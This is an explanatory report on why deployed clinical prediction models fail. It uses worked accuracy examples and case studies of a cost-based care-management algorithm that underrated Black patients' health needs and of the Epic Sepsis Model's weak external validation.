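# Failures of deployed clinical prediction models as cases of wrong objectives and shifted populations

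## How clinical prediction models work and how they can fail in use

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained model that turns data about a patient into a risk score used in care. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as a fracture or death. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting research on such models, lists familiar examples such as the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, FRAX for fractures and EuroSCORE II for cardiac surgery. Researchers publish thousands of models a year, and most hospitals now run at least a few. Using 2025 survey responses from 2,203 US hospitals, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 70% used AI to predict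 the course or risks of inpatients and 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up.

A clinical prediction model's score can determine who gets an alert, a nurse's attention, a transplant or another week of paid care. When a model fails, it is often because its builders chose the wrong thing to predict, or because the patients, records or clinical practice where it is used differ from those in the data used to build it. Ward staff may complain that the alerts are no good in either case, but the two problems need different fixes.

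### From patient data to an action

Clinical prediction models are built from the records of past patients. Each record supplies inputs, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results, and a label, which is the recorded quantity the model should predict, such as death in hospital, a billing code for sepsis or next year's cost. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels. In logistic regression, an older method still in wide use, every input has a weight. The model adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, and training searches for the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. Neural networks have far more weights and can capture more complicated patterns, but they are also trained only to match the labels.

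A predicted probability affects care only after someone attaches a threshold and an action to it. ADNEX, for example, estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumor is to be malignant. Its builders used data on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The label is malignancy, and the action is a choice between advanced and conservative surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) derives the threshold from the consequences of the two possible errors. If advanced surgery brings a benefit B to a woman with cancer and a harm H to a woman without it, then at a cancer risk of p the operation is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H. The break-even threshold t therefore satisfies t / (1 − t) = H / B. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for ADNEX, which implies that the benefit is nine times the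 harm and that they will accept up to nine unneeded operations for each cancer treated. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range at 5% to 40%. No dataset can settle which threshold is right, because the choice depends on a judgment of how bad each error is.

### Measures of accuracy

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 70 (7%) have some disease, and a model that sorts them as follows.

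| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 93 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 837 | 865 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 42 of 70, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 837 of 930, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, 42 of 135, or 31%. A nurse deciding whether to hurry to the bedside needs the PPV, because sensitivity and specificity describe patients grouped by outcome, and nobody knows the outcome when an alert fires.

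All three figures change if the hospital moves the threshold, whereas the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or "c statistic" in much of the medical literature) covers every threshold. Pairing each of the 70 cases with each of the 930 non-cases gives 65,100 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the case has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change it, although following the model would then mean advising against advanced surgery for women at extremely high risk.

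Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 should have the disease, and across the 1,000 patients above, the predicted risks should add up to about 70. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, its AUROC was 0.91, but 23% more tumors were malignant than it predicted. This was an external validation, a test of a finished model on patients from outside the data used to build it. An internal validation, in which builders hold back or reuse part of their own dataset, cannot show that patients elsewhere are different.

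No AUROC is high enough to show by itself that a model is worth using, because AUROC does not account for the harm errors do. Net benefit accounts for it by weighting each false alarm by t / (1 − t), where t is the risk threshold for flagging a patient, and subtracting the weighted total from the number of true positives. At a threshold of 10%, the weight is one ninth. The model in the table then scores 42 − 93/9, or about 32 per 1,000 patients, which is as good as finding 32 cases with no false alarms. Flagging nobody scores zero, and flagging everybody scores about −33.

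### Where a wrong specification enters

A model's specification consists of the label, training objective, accuracy measure, alert threshold and the action tied to the score, which together define what the model should do. These choices follow in order from the model's purpose. The model is misspecified if any of them does not match that purpose, and good later choices do not correct an earlier mismatch.

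The step from purpose to label is the hardest to check. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health-care organizations, distinguishes the ideal target from the variable that an algorithm actually predicts. For a program that offers extra help to sick people, the ideal target is their future health needs. No dataset records those needs directly, so builders choose a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. One widely used algorithm used health-care cost as its proxy, although Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick White patients. This led to label-choice bias, which is the error for a group that comes from predicting one label when another would fit the purpose better.

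Ordinary accuracy tests do not catch this, because they compare predictions with the same label that training used. The cost algorithm predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that the bias can be found only by stating the ideal target and checking the algorithm against it. Fairness tests can also miss the problem, according to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), since an algorithm can satisfy them for every group while predicting the wrong quantity. Medical labels also record what happened under the treatment patients received, whereas a doctor deciding whether to treat wants to know what would happen without it. A patient who survived because of intensive care is recorded as a survivor, just like one who was never in danger.

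Choosing the candidate model with the highest AUROC favors good ranking across all thresholds, including ones that no hospital would use. A common statistical method sets the threshold where sensitivity plus specificity is greatest. Van Calster and colleagues explain that, for a well-calibrated model, this threshold equals the share of patients who have the disease. Of the 894 women in the ADNEX test, 49% had cancer, so the method would set the threshold near 49%. That implies a missed cancer and an unneeded operation are about equally bad, whereas the usual threshold implies the missed cancer is nine times worse.

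The action taken in response to a prediction can be wrong even when every earlier step was right. Extra care does not always help the highest-risk patients most, and an alert may change nothing if the patient is already being treated for the condition.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A model with a sound specification can still fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it was built on and the data it is used on. We write x for the inputs and y for the outcome.

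Sometimes the patients differ from those the model was trained on, so the distribution of x changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of a model trained on brain scans of mostly older people and then used on people of a different age, whose brains differ in size and appearance.

Sometimes a disease is more or less common where a model is used than where it was developed, but presents the same way in those who have it. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists "label shift", "prevalence shift" and "prior probability shift" as names for this. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumors in which 26% of patients at oncology centers had a malignant tumor, compared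 with 10% at other centers.

The relation between inputs and outcome can also change, so that patients with the same x face a different risk of y. This is called concept shift. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) attributes it to standards of care that differ between centers and to risk factors missing from the dataset. In cardiac surgery in Great Britain and Ireland, for example, the average risk of death in hospital that EuroSCORE predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over the decade to 2011, as patients grew older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. But actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The AUROC did not decline systematically, so anyone monitoring only that measure would have missed the problem.

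The effect of disease frequency is easy to underrate, and the table of 1,000 patients makes it concrete. Suppose the hospital extends the same model to wards where 2% of patients have the disease instead of 7%. Sensitivity is still 60%, so the model flags 12 of the 20 cases. Specificity is still 90%, so it also flags 98 of the 980 others. The PPV is now 12 of 110, or about 11%, down from 31%. In general,

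PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Roughly one alert in three used to identify a sick patient, but now only one in nine does, though the model hasn't changed. If finding a true case is worth nine false alarms, net benefit drops from about 32 per 1,000 patients to about 1, and the hospital could switch the alerts off and lose almost nothing. These figures depend on sensitivity and specificity staying constant. A 2021 primer, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, treats that as a fair working rule but notes that in practice both can vary with prevalence, for instance because the populations differ.

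The example also shows that the three kinds of shift overlap. A flagged patient's risk has changed, which looks like concept shift, but only because the disease is rarer. The builders can correct for this with simple arithmetic. The odds of disease among all patients fell from 70:930 to 20:980, about 0.27 times their old value, and multiplying a flagged patient's old odds (42:93) by that factor gives the new odds (12:98). When treatment has improved or doctors have begun to record things differently, no such simple correction is available, and the builders need fresh data.

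In practice, it is rarely obvious which type of failure has occurred. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) traces shifts to changes in technology, in populations and settings, and in behavior, and several of these can happen together. Its supplement cites a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUROC fell from 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data to 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. The drop alone does not identify the cause. AUROC can fall even when every relation in the model still holds, because the new patients are more alike and therefore harder to rank. A validation of 104 cardiovascular models, cited by Van Calster and colleagues (2023), found a median AUROC of 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for the mix of patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a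 third of the loss came from the patients being more alike.

Shifts are also hard to notice. Castro and colleagues stress that new patients arrive without true labels, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that testing directly for a change in disease frequency requires true outcomes from both before and after deployment. Clinicians are badly placed to notice shifts themselves because they see alerts one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, observes that they cannot judge calibration across a population that way.

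### Why medicine has a record, and what it leaves out

Failures in medicine are nonetheless unusually well documented. The patient's file often records the eventual outcome. For many conditions, a reference test gives the correct answer independently of the model, such as a biopsy for a tumor or an arterial blood sample for oxygen. Hospitals also often store the model's scores with the laboratory results, so researchers can compare predictions with outcomes years later. Obermeyer and colleagues advise organizations that have lost track of their algorithms to search their health records for variables with names containing "score", "risk" or "predict". They call health care a good "model system" for studying algorithmic bias, because algorithms there operate at massive scale and researchers can examine them on the servers of many organizations.

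The public record of failures is selective because failures surface where outsiders obtain data. The audit of the cost algorithm used data from patients at one academic hospital, and a sepsis model made by Epic, a vendor of health-record software, ran in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Many hospitals check their own models, but unpublished checks add nothing to the public record, whether the results are good or bad. The known cases therefore show how models fail and how large the errors can be, but not what share of models fail. Obermeyer and colleagues report that, in their work, models with the wrong target were far more common than models that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some groups. That finding comes from one team's work with the organizations it worked with, and there is no random sample to compare it with.

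In this report, a model counts as deployed once its output reaches someone who decides about a patient's care or coverage. Hospitals sometimes run a model silently first, with its scores hidden from clinicians, as Finlayson and colleagues recommend for any new setting. This trial does not count as deployment. A test on stored records is relevant to deployment if hospitals are acting on the same model elsewhere.

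Pulse oximeters can also be treated as prediction models, although few people would call them that. The device shines light through the skin, measures how much the tissue absorbs, and uses an algorithm to estimate the oxygen level in arterial blood. Clinicians act on this estimate directly, and some risk scores use it as an input. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (2019) reports that a model may lose accuracy when its inputs are measured differently in use than in development, for example with another manufacturer's test. An oximeter that reads too high for patients with darker skin can similarly introduce error into every score and treatment rule that uses the reading without correction.

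## An audit of an algorithm that used health-care cost to stand for need

Unlike a score that relies on a faulty oximeter reading, the cost algorithm had ordinary inputs but a flawed label. The case is unusually well documented because Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and to the patients' later medical records. Auditors without such access may show that a product's results differ by race, but they usually have to guess why.

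### The program and the data

The algorithm selects patients for "high-risk care management", a program that gives people with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want them to go to the patients who would benefit most. Measuring benefit would mean estimating each patient's health with and without the program. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so the algorithm only has to predict need. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

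The audit covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White, and together they contributed about 100,000 patient-years of data. All were insured, 71% through commercial plans and 29% through Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65. The algorithm calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. It was trained to predict total medical spending in the coming year.

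The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary care doctor background information and a prompt to consider enrollment.

### Accurate on cost, biased on health

Let R be the risk score, Y an outcome in the year the score covers, and B and W the Black and White patients. The audit's test was whether

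E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B],

or in words, whether Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. Everything depends on what Y is. The team ran the test once with cost and once with health, which they measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar health-care costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier clinical studies, the team calculated that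 such gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

The program could have distorted this comparison, since patients with high scores were more likely to receive its help and might have become healthier during the year. The team ran several checks that ruled out a large effect of this kind.

The two results are consistent because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses. Without these adjustments, Black patients in the sample cost more on average ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they were sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. They made nearly twice as many emergency visits but fewer outpatient visits, and less of their spending went to specialists and inpatient surgery.

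A simplified model shows why accurate cost prediction had to produce the bias. Suppose each chronic condition adds b dollars to a patient's yearly cost C, and Black patients cost w dollars less at any number of conditions H:

White patients: C = a + bH

Black patients: C = a + bH − w

If the score is calibrated for cost in both groups, average C is equal at any score r. Setting the two averages equal gives

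E[H | r, B] − E[H | r, W] = w / b.

The health gap disappears only if w is zero. With invented figures of $1,800 for w and $3,600 for b, Black patients would be sicker by half a condition at every score. The real relation is not a straight line, so the real gap varies with the score. But the formula does not include the quality of the model, so a developer who predicted cost more accurately, with more data or a neural network, would not remove the gap.

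*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) observes that researchers often assume a proxy differs from the true label only by random noise. Such noise would make the ranking less accurate within both groups, whereas the $1,801 shortfall in cost affected only one.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad reasons for the lower spending. Poverty makes it harder to use care even with insurance, because people lack transport, have children to look after or cannot leave work. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination, mistrust or poor communication. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor and found that patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care from Black doctors.

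Withholding race from the algorithm could not help, because the difference came from the label. More data on Black patients would not have helped either, since their records would have carried the same low costs. Experiments on seven datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) support this more generally. The team either removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of that group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones. They also varied how strongly the inputs revealed group membership. When the models were tested on unaltered data, removing people had done less harm than the literature had led the team to expect, and much less than wrong labels combined with inputs that revealed group membership.

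Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, calculated how far off common fairness measures could be if the recorded outcome was a biased proxy for the real one. Predictive parity measures were the most sensitive to this bias. They compare actual outcomes among people who received the same prediction, as the audit's cost test did. Of the benchmark datasets the team examined, 69% had a proxy of this kind as their outcome.

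### What a different label changes

To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a corrected list. They replaced White patients above a threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used patients' health in the year after scoring, which isn't available when a model scores them.

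The team's label experiments give a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The team trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospitalizations), or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

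| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of the three on accuracy. The model trained on chronic conditions finds almost as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total cost, yet nearly twice as many of the patients it selects are Black. For two scores R and R′ trained on different labels, and a threshold t that selects groups of similar size, the paper's test for label-choice bias is whether

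p(B | R > t) = p(B | R′ > t).

A failed test shows that the choice of label matters to Black patients, but not which label is right. A higher share of Black patients is not in itself a sign of less bias. The evidence against the cost label comes from comparing the health of Black and white patients with equal scores.

### Doctors and the manufacturer

Doctors could have corrected for the algorithm's bias, since most enrollment passed through them. The patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, were 19.2% Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients at each score level but chosen them at random, 18.3% would have been Black. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate their effect, because chance could easily have produced the difference (P = 0.83). Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions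 would have produced a group that was 29.2% Black and had 7.6% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.3% for actual enrollment. These simulations ignore eligibility limits and patients who would decline, so a real program could not match them exactly.

The team contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same pattern, so it was not limited to one hospital's patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Both figures rely on the count of chronic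 conditions, so they cannot show whether the count itself is biased. The paper describes adding the change to the product as a goal, not as something the company had done.

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix label bias without new statistical methods for separating predictions from race. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) give another reason to start with the label, arguing that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalized groups and can leave every group worse off.

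*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) examines what the hospital and developer could have known beforehand. Comparing claims with clinical records by race would have exposed the problem with using cost as a proxy before anyone used the algorithm. But even full access to the algorithm would not have shown who would end up in the program, because enrollment depends on whether staff can reach patients, whether patients trust them and whether they share a language. A hospital learns that only by running the program. The 2019 audit measured who was sick at a given score, but not how much health patients lost by missing a place.

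### Objections to the argument

There were sensible reasons to use cost as the label. Part of the program's aim is to reduce spending, and it is reasonable to expect the largest savings among the most expensive patients. Predicting cost was also standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

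Obermeyer and colleagues reply that care management does not reduce all costs. It works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in the hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A payer interested only in money should therefore prefer to predict avoidable cost. In the label experiments, total cost was a poor label even for this financial purpose. The model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5% of that cost, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model. Black patients made up 21.0% of those it selected, compared with 14.1% for the total-cost model.

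Cost is the right label when the user needs to predict spending. *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI), concerns formulas that set payments to health plans by predicting their members' spending, which the payments have to cover. Fairness is still an issue because past spending reflects past disparities, and the brief proposes adjusting the spending targets.

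Another objection is that diagnosis counts also depend on access to care. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have untreated diabetes and no diagnosis. If that happens more often to Black patients, the measured gap of 4.8 to 3.8 conditions understates the true difference in illness. It also weakens the audit's remedy, because a model trained on diagnosis counts would still overlook people whom nobody has diagnosed. Blood pressure and laboratory values partly address this problem because they measure illness more directly, but they exist only for patients who came in for a test.

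Other parts of the medical record have similar gaps. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examines family history of disease, which is less complete in Black patients' records. A model that ignored race underpredicted their risk. Letting the model use race raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Adding race helped to correct the predictions in that case because the fault was in an input. In the cost algorithm, it would have made the predicted costs reflect the gap in spending more closely.

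The hardest objection is to the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. Some very sick patients may be beyond the help of a nurse's phone calls, while patients with a single badly controlled condition might gain a great deal. The audit measured only need, not treatment benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues say openly that health systems make this assumption, but they do not test it. Their criticism still holds because the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, and cost was a biased label for those needs. But choosing patients by their number of chronic conditions would not necessarily direct help to those who would benefit most.

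Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, extend the argument to other uses of prediction in health care and other social sectors. They hold that mismeasured labels are a distinct source of racial bias and harder to detect than other sources. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) describes a related case in which the problem was how the predictions would be used. Developers built a model of hospital length of stay so that case managers could speed up the discharge of patients with short predicted stays. Patients from poorer zip codes tended to stay longer, so this rule would have directed help away from them, even if the predictions had been perfectly accurate. The developers abandoned the model before deployment.

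### Testing for the wrong target

In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, the statistician Amanda Coston proposes a statistical test of what a model predicts. The idea comes from psychology, where a questionnaire for depression lacks discriminant validity if it measures anxiety just as well. For a prediction model, the tester names one or more acceptable outcomes and one outcome the model should not predict.

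The tester first uses held-out data to convert the model's score into a calibrated probability for each outcome separately. Each person then has a loss, or penalty for inaccurate prediction, on every outcome. With one acceptable outcome Y and one forbidden outcome Z, the null hypothesis is

E[loss on Z] ≤ E[loss on Y],

meaning that the model predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the acceptable one. The tester tries to reject this by comparing the two losses person by person. If there are several acceptable outcomes, the tester ranks the losses within each person and checks whether the forbidden outcome comes out worse more often than chance would explain. Rejection is evidence that the model is not predicting the forbidden outcome. Failure to reject is inconclusive, because the sample may simply be too small.

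Coston tried the test on a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades will be above the median. The model passed with gender as the forbidden outcome but not with race. Its AUROC was 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.89 for whether the student was white. A version trained to suppress information about race also failed.

That last result is weaker than it looks. In this dataset 93% of students are white, so a model with no information about race could give everyone a 93% probability of being white. Its log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened) would be only 0.07 for 93% of students, whereas a correct prediction about grades made with 70% confidence has a log loss of 0.36. A score that was useful for grades and carried no racial information could therefore still fail. Calibrating each outcome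 separately does not remove this effect, although it is meant to correct for how common the outcomes are. The AUROC of 0.89 is better evidence about the original model because it does not depend on the proportions of the two groups.

Coston cites the cost algorithm as motivation but does not test it. A test that named race as the forbidden outcome would have missed the problem, because the algorithm's scores barely differed by race. The average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile and the average White patient at the 50th. A tester would have had to name cost instead, and anyone who thought to do so would already have suspected the problem. Passing that test would still not have shown that the algorithm predicted need, since a model can predict an acceptable proxy better than a forbidden one when both are poor measures of the real target.

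The remaining difficulty is getting developers to consider other labels at all. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) has them ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) revisits the choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, and reports that its method could identify the least biased label from a small, racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. A hospital could run such a check before buying a product if it had clinical records to compare with the claims.

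### Cost labels in 2025 and 2026

There is no public count of how many health systems still choose patients by predicted cost. The clearest recent evidence comes from California's Department of Health Care Services, which runs Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people with low incomes. The department's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) lists models focused on cost and past use of care among the problems with existing tools, and reports that Medi-Cal's health plans have used a variety of such tools, many of them proprietary. The California Welfare and Institutions Code now requires Medi-Cal's risk algorithms to reduce bias by considering how ill people are relative to the care they use, along with risk factors beyond cost.

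The department's replacement consists of thirteen models for adults, children, and pregnant or recently pregnant people, none of which uses cost as its label. The models for adults and children predict bad events such as hospital emergencies, social problems such as losing housing, and underuse of care. The underuse models flag people likely to miss care they need, such as someone who has no primary care visit after going to an emergency department. Such a person may cost little, and a cost model would then score them as healthy. Across the ten models for adults and children, AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. Among adults in the highest risk tier, about 57% went on to have at least one of the predicted outcomes, but the tier contained only 23% of all adults who had one. DHCS had aimed to keep that tier to about 10% of members, to match what the plans could handle.

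The new models depend entirely on claims and eligibility data, so the objection about diagnoses applies to them too. A model can detect from claims that someone with diagnosed depression has stopped filling prescriptions, but there is no such gap to detect for a person whose depression no doctor has recorded. According to DHCS's *About RSST*, plans must use the state's risk tiers from January 1, 2027, but the tiers are meant to support existing tools, not replace them, so older tools may remain in use.

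Similar approaches continue elsewhere. *Mapping Healthcare Needs* (Genovese, Rizzo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 tools for sorting populations by health-care need, only nine of which had a peer-reviewed validation. One of them, the ACG system from Johns Hopkins University, groups patients by diagnoses and expected use of resources, and the Italian region of Veneto has used it to divide residents into six "resource utilization bands". Researchers in Norway are still building models with cost as the label. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* (2026) reports good calibration in outside data and proposes using the predictions to target prevention. The American algorithm was also well calibrated on cost, so good calibration does not show whether Norwegians with equal predicted costs are equally ill.

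## External validation of the first Epic Sepsis Model

The cost algorithm's label was what insurers had paid, and the first Epic Sepsis Model's label was whether clinicians had recognized a patient as septic. But the sepsis model was meant to find septic patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an out-of-control response to infection. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Studies have linked prompt antibiotics and fluids to lower mortality, but the early signs are vague. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) also notes that sepsis has no validated reference test. Anyone who builds or tests a sepsis model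 therefore has to choose a definition of sepsis and a moment at which it begins. Much of the later dispute about Epic's model was about those two choices.

### How the model worked

The model is a penalized logistic regression, which means that training penalizes large weights so that the model relies less on chance patterns. Epic built it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Emily Barey of Epic told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the company had studied hundreds of variables and settled on 50. They include vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses, past hospital visits and medication orders.

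The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage chance of developing sepsis. At the University of Michigan, the software recalculated the score every 15 minutes. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6. If the score is read as a probability, a threshold of 6% means accepting about 16 false alarms to find one case.

Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, explained in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic labeled all cases with a sepsis billing code as sepsis. It set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

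### The test at Michigan

Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published the first independent validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They used the stored scores of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan's academic health system between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted patients as septic if they met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) surveillance definition, or if they had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. By this standard, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

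The team counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis and took the highest one for each hospitalization. The AUROC was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64. Epic's internal documents and earlier results that it had reported with customers gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Calibration was also poor. With the alert threshold at 6, the team's totals imply these counts:

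| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. It would have raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations, with a positive predictive value of 12%. Even if clinicians responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they reevaluated patients at every alert, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation.

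So many false alarms wear people down. Anand Habib, a physician who co-wrote the journal's editorial on the study, described a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a fast heartbeat. The record system flagged the patient as possibly septic two or three times a day, and nurses worried that they were failing in their care, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021).

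The team also compared the model's alerts with what clinicians had done. It counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. As Kamran and colleagues note, the team had excluded hospitalizations in which the model could have alerted staff, so the care did not depend on the model's alerts. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

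These 183 are 7% of all septic patients, not 7% of those whom clinicians had missed, as press reports often said. Of the 1,709 septic patients the model did not flag, 60% received timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 whom neither the model nor the clinicians caught in time. Clinicians were therefore late with about 870 patients. The model flagged about a fifth of them, which is better than 7%, but it produced 38 alerts for every such patient it flagged.

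The value of the alerts depends on which ones count as successes. At a threshold of 6%, each false alarm counts 6/94 as much as a correct alert. Counting all 843 septic patients with an alert as successes gives a net benefit of 843 − 6,128 × 6/94, or about 450 cases. But 660 of them received antibiotics on time without the model's help. If their alerts are weighted like false alarms, the net benefit is 183 − 6,788 × 6/94, or about −250, which is worse than having no alerts. The true value is probably between the two, since an alert might lead to closer monitoring or earlier fluids for a patient already being treated.

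### A label made from clinicians' decisions

Singh considered billing codes a poor guide to who has sepsis because billing practices differ between hospitals and between departments. Wong told MedCity News that Epic had in effect trained the model to identify patients a hospital would bill for sepsis.

The resulting errors are systematic. If clinicians miss a patient's sepsis, the hospital doesn't bill for it, and the patient enters the training data as a non-case. Training then treats that patient's low blood pressure and rapid breathing as evidence against sepsis. This lowers scores for patients who resemble the ones clinicians miss, for whom a warning would be most useful.

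The definition of onset is also a problem. A clinician who suspects sepsis may order a lactate test, a blood culture and antibiotics over several hours. If one of the later orders marks the onset, a model with access to the earlier orders can use them to predict it. Singh summarized this by saying that Epic's model predicted only the sepsis that clinicians had noticed, when they noticed it.

Michigan's definition also depended partly on clinicians' judgment, since one of the two ways to meet it required a diagnosis code. Even a purely clinical definition may not give the right timing. *Sepsis-3*, the international consensus definition, dates onset from measured organ dysfunction. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels* (2025), a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers, found that the times at which they would recommend treatment diverged from such labels.

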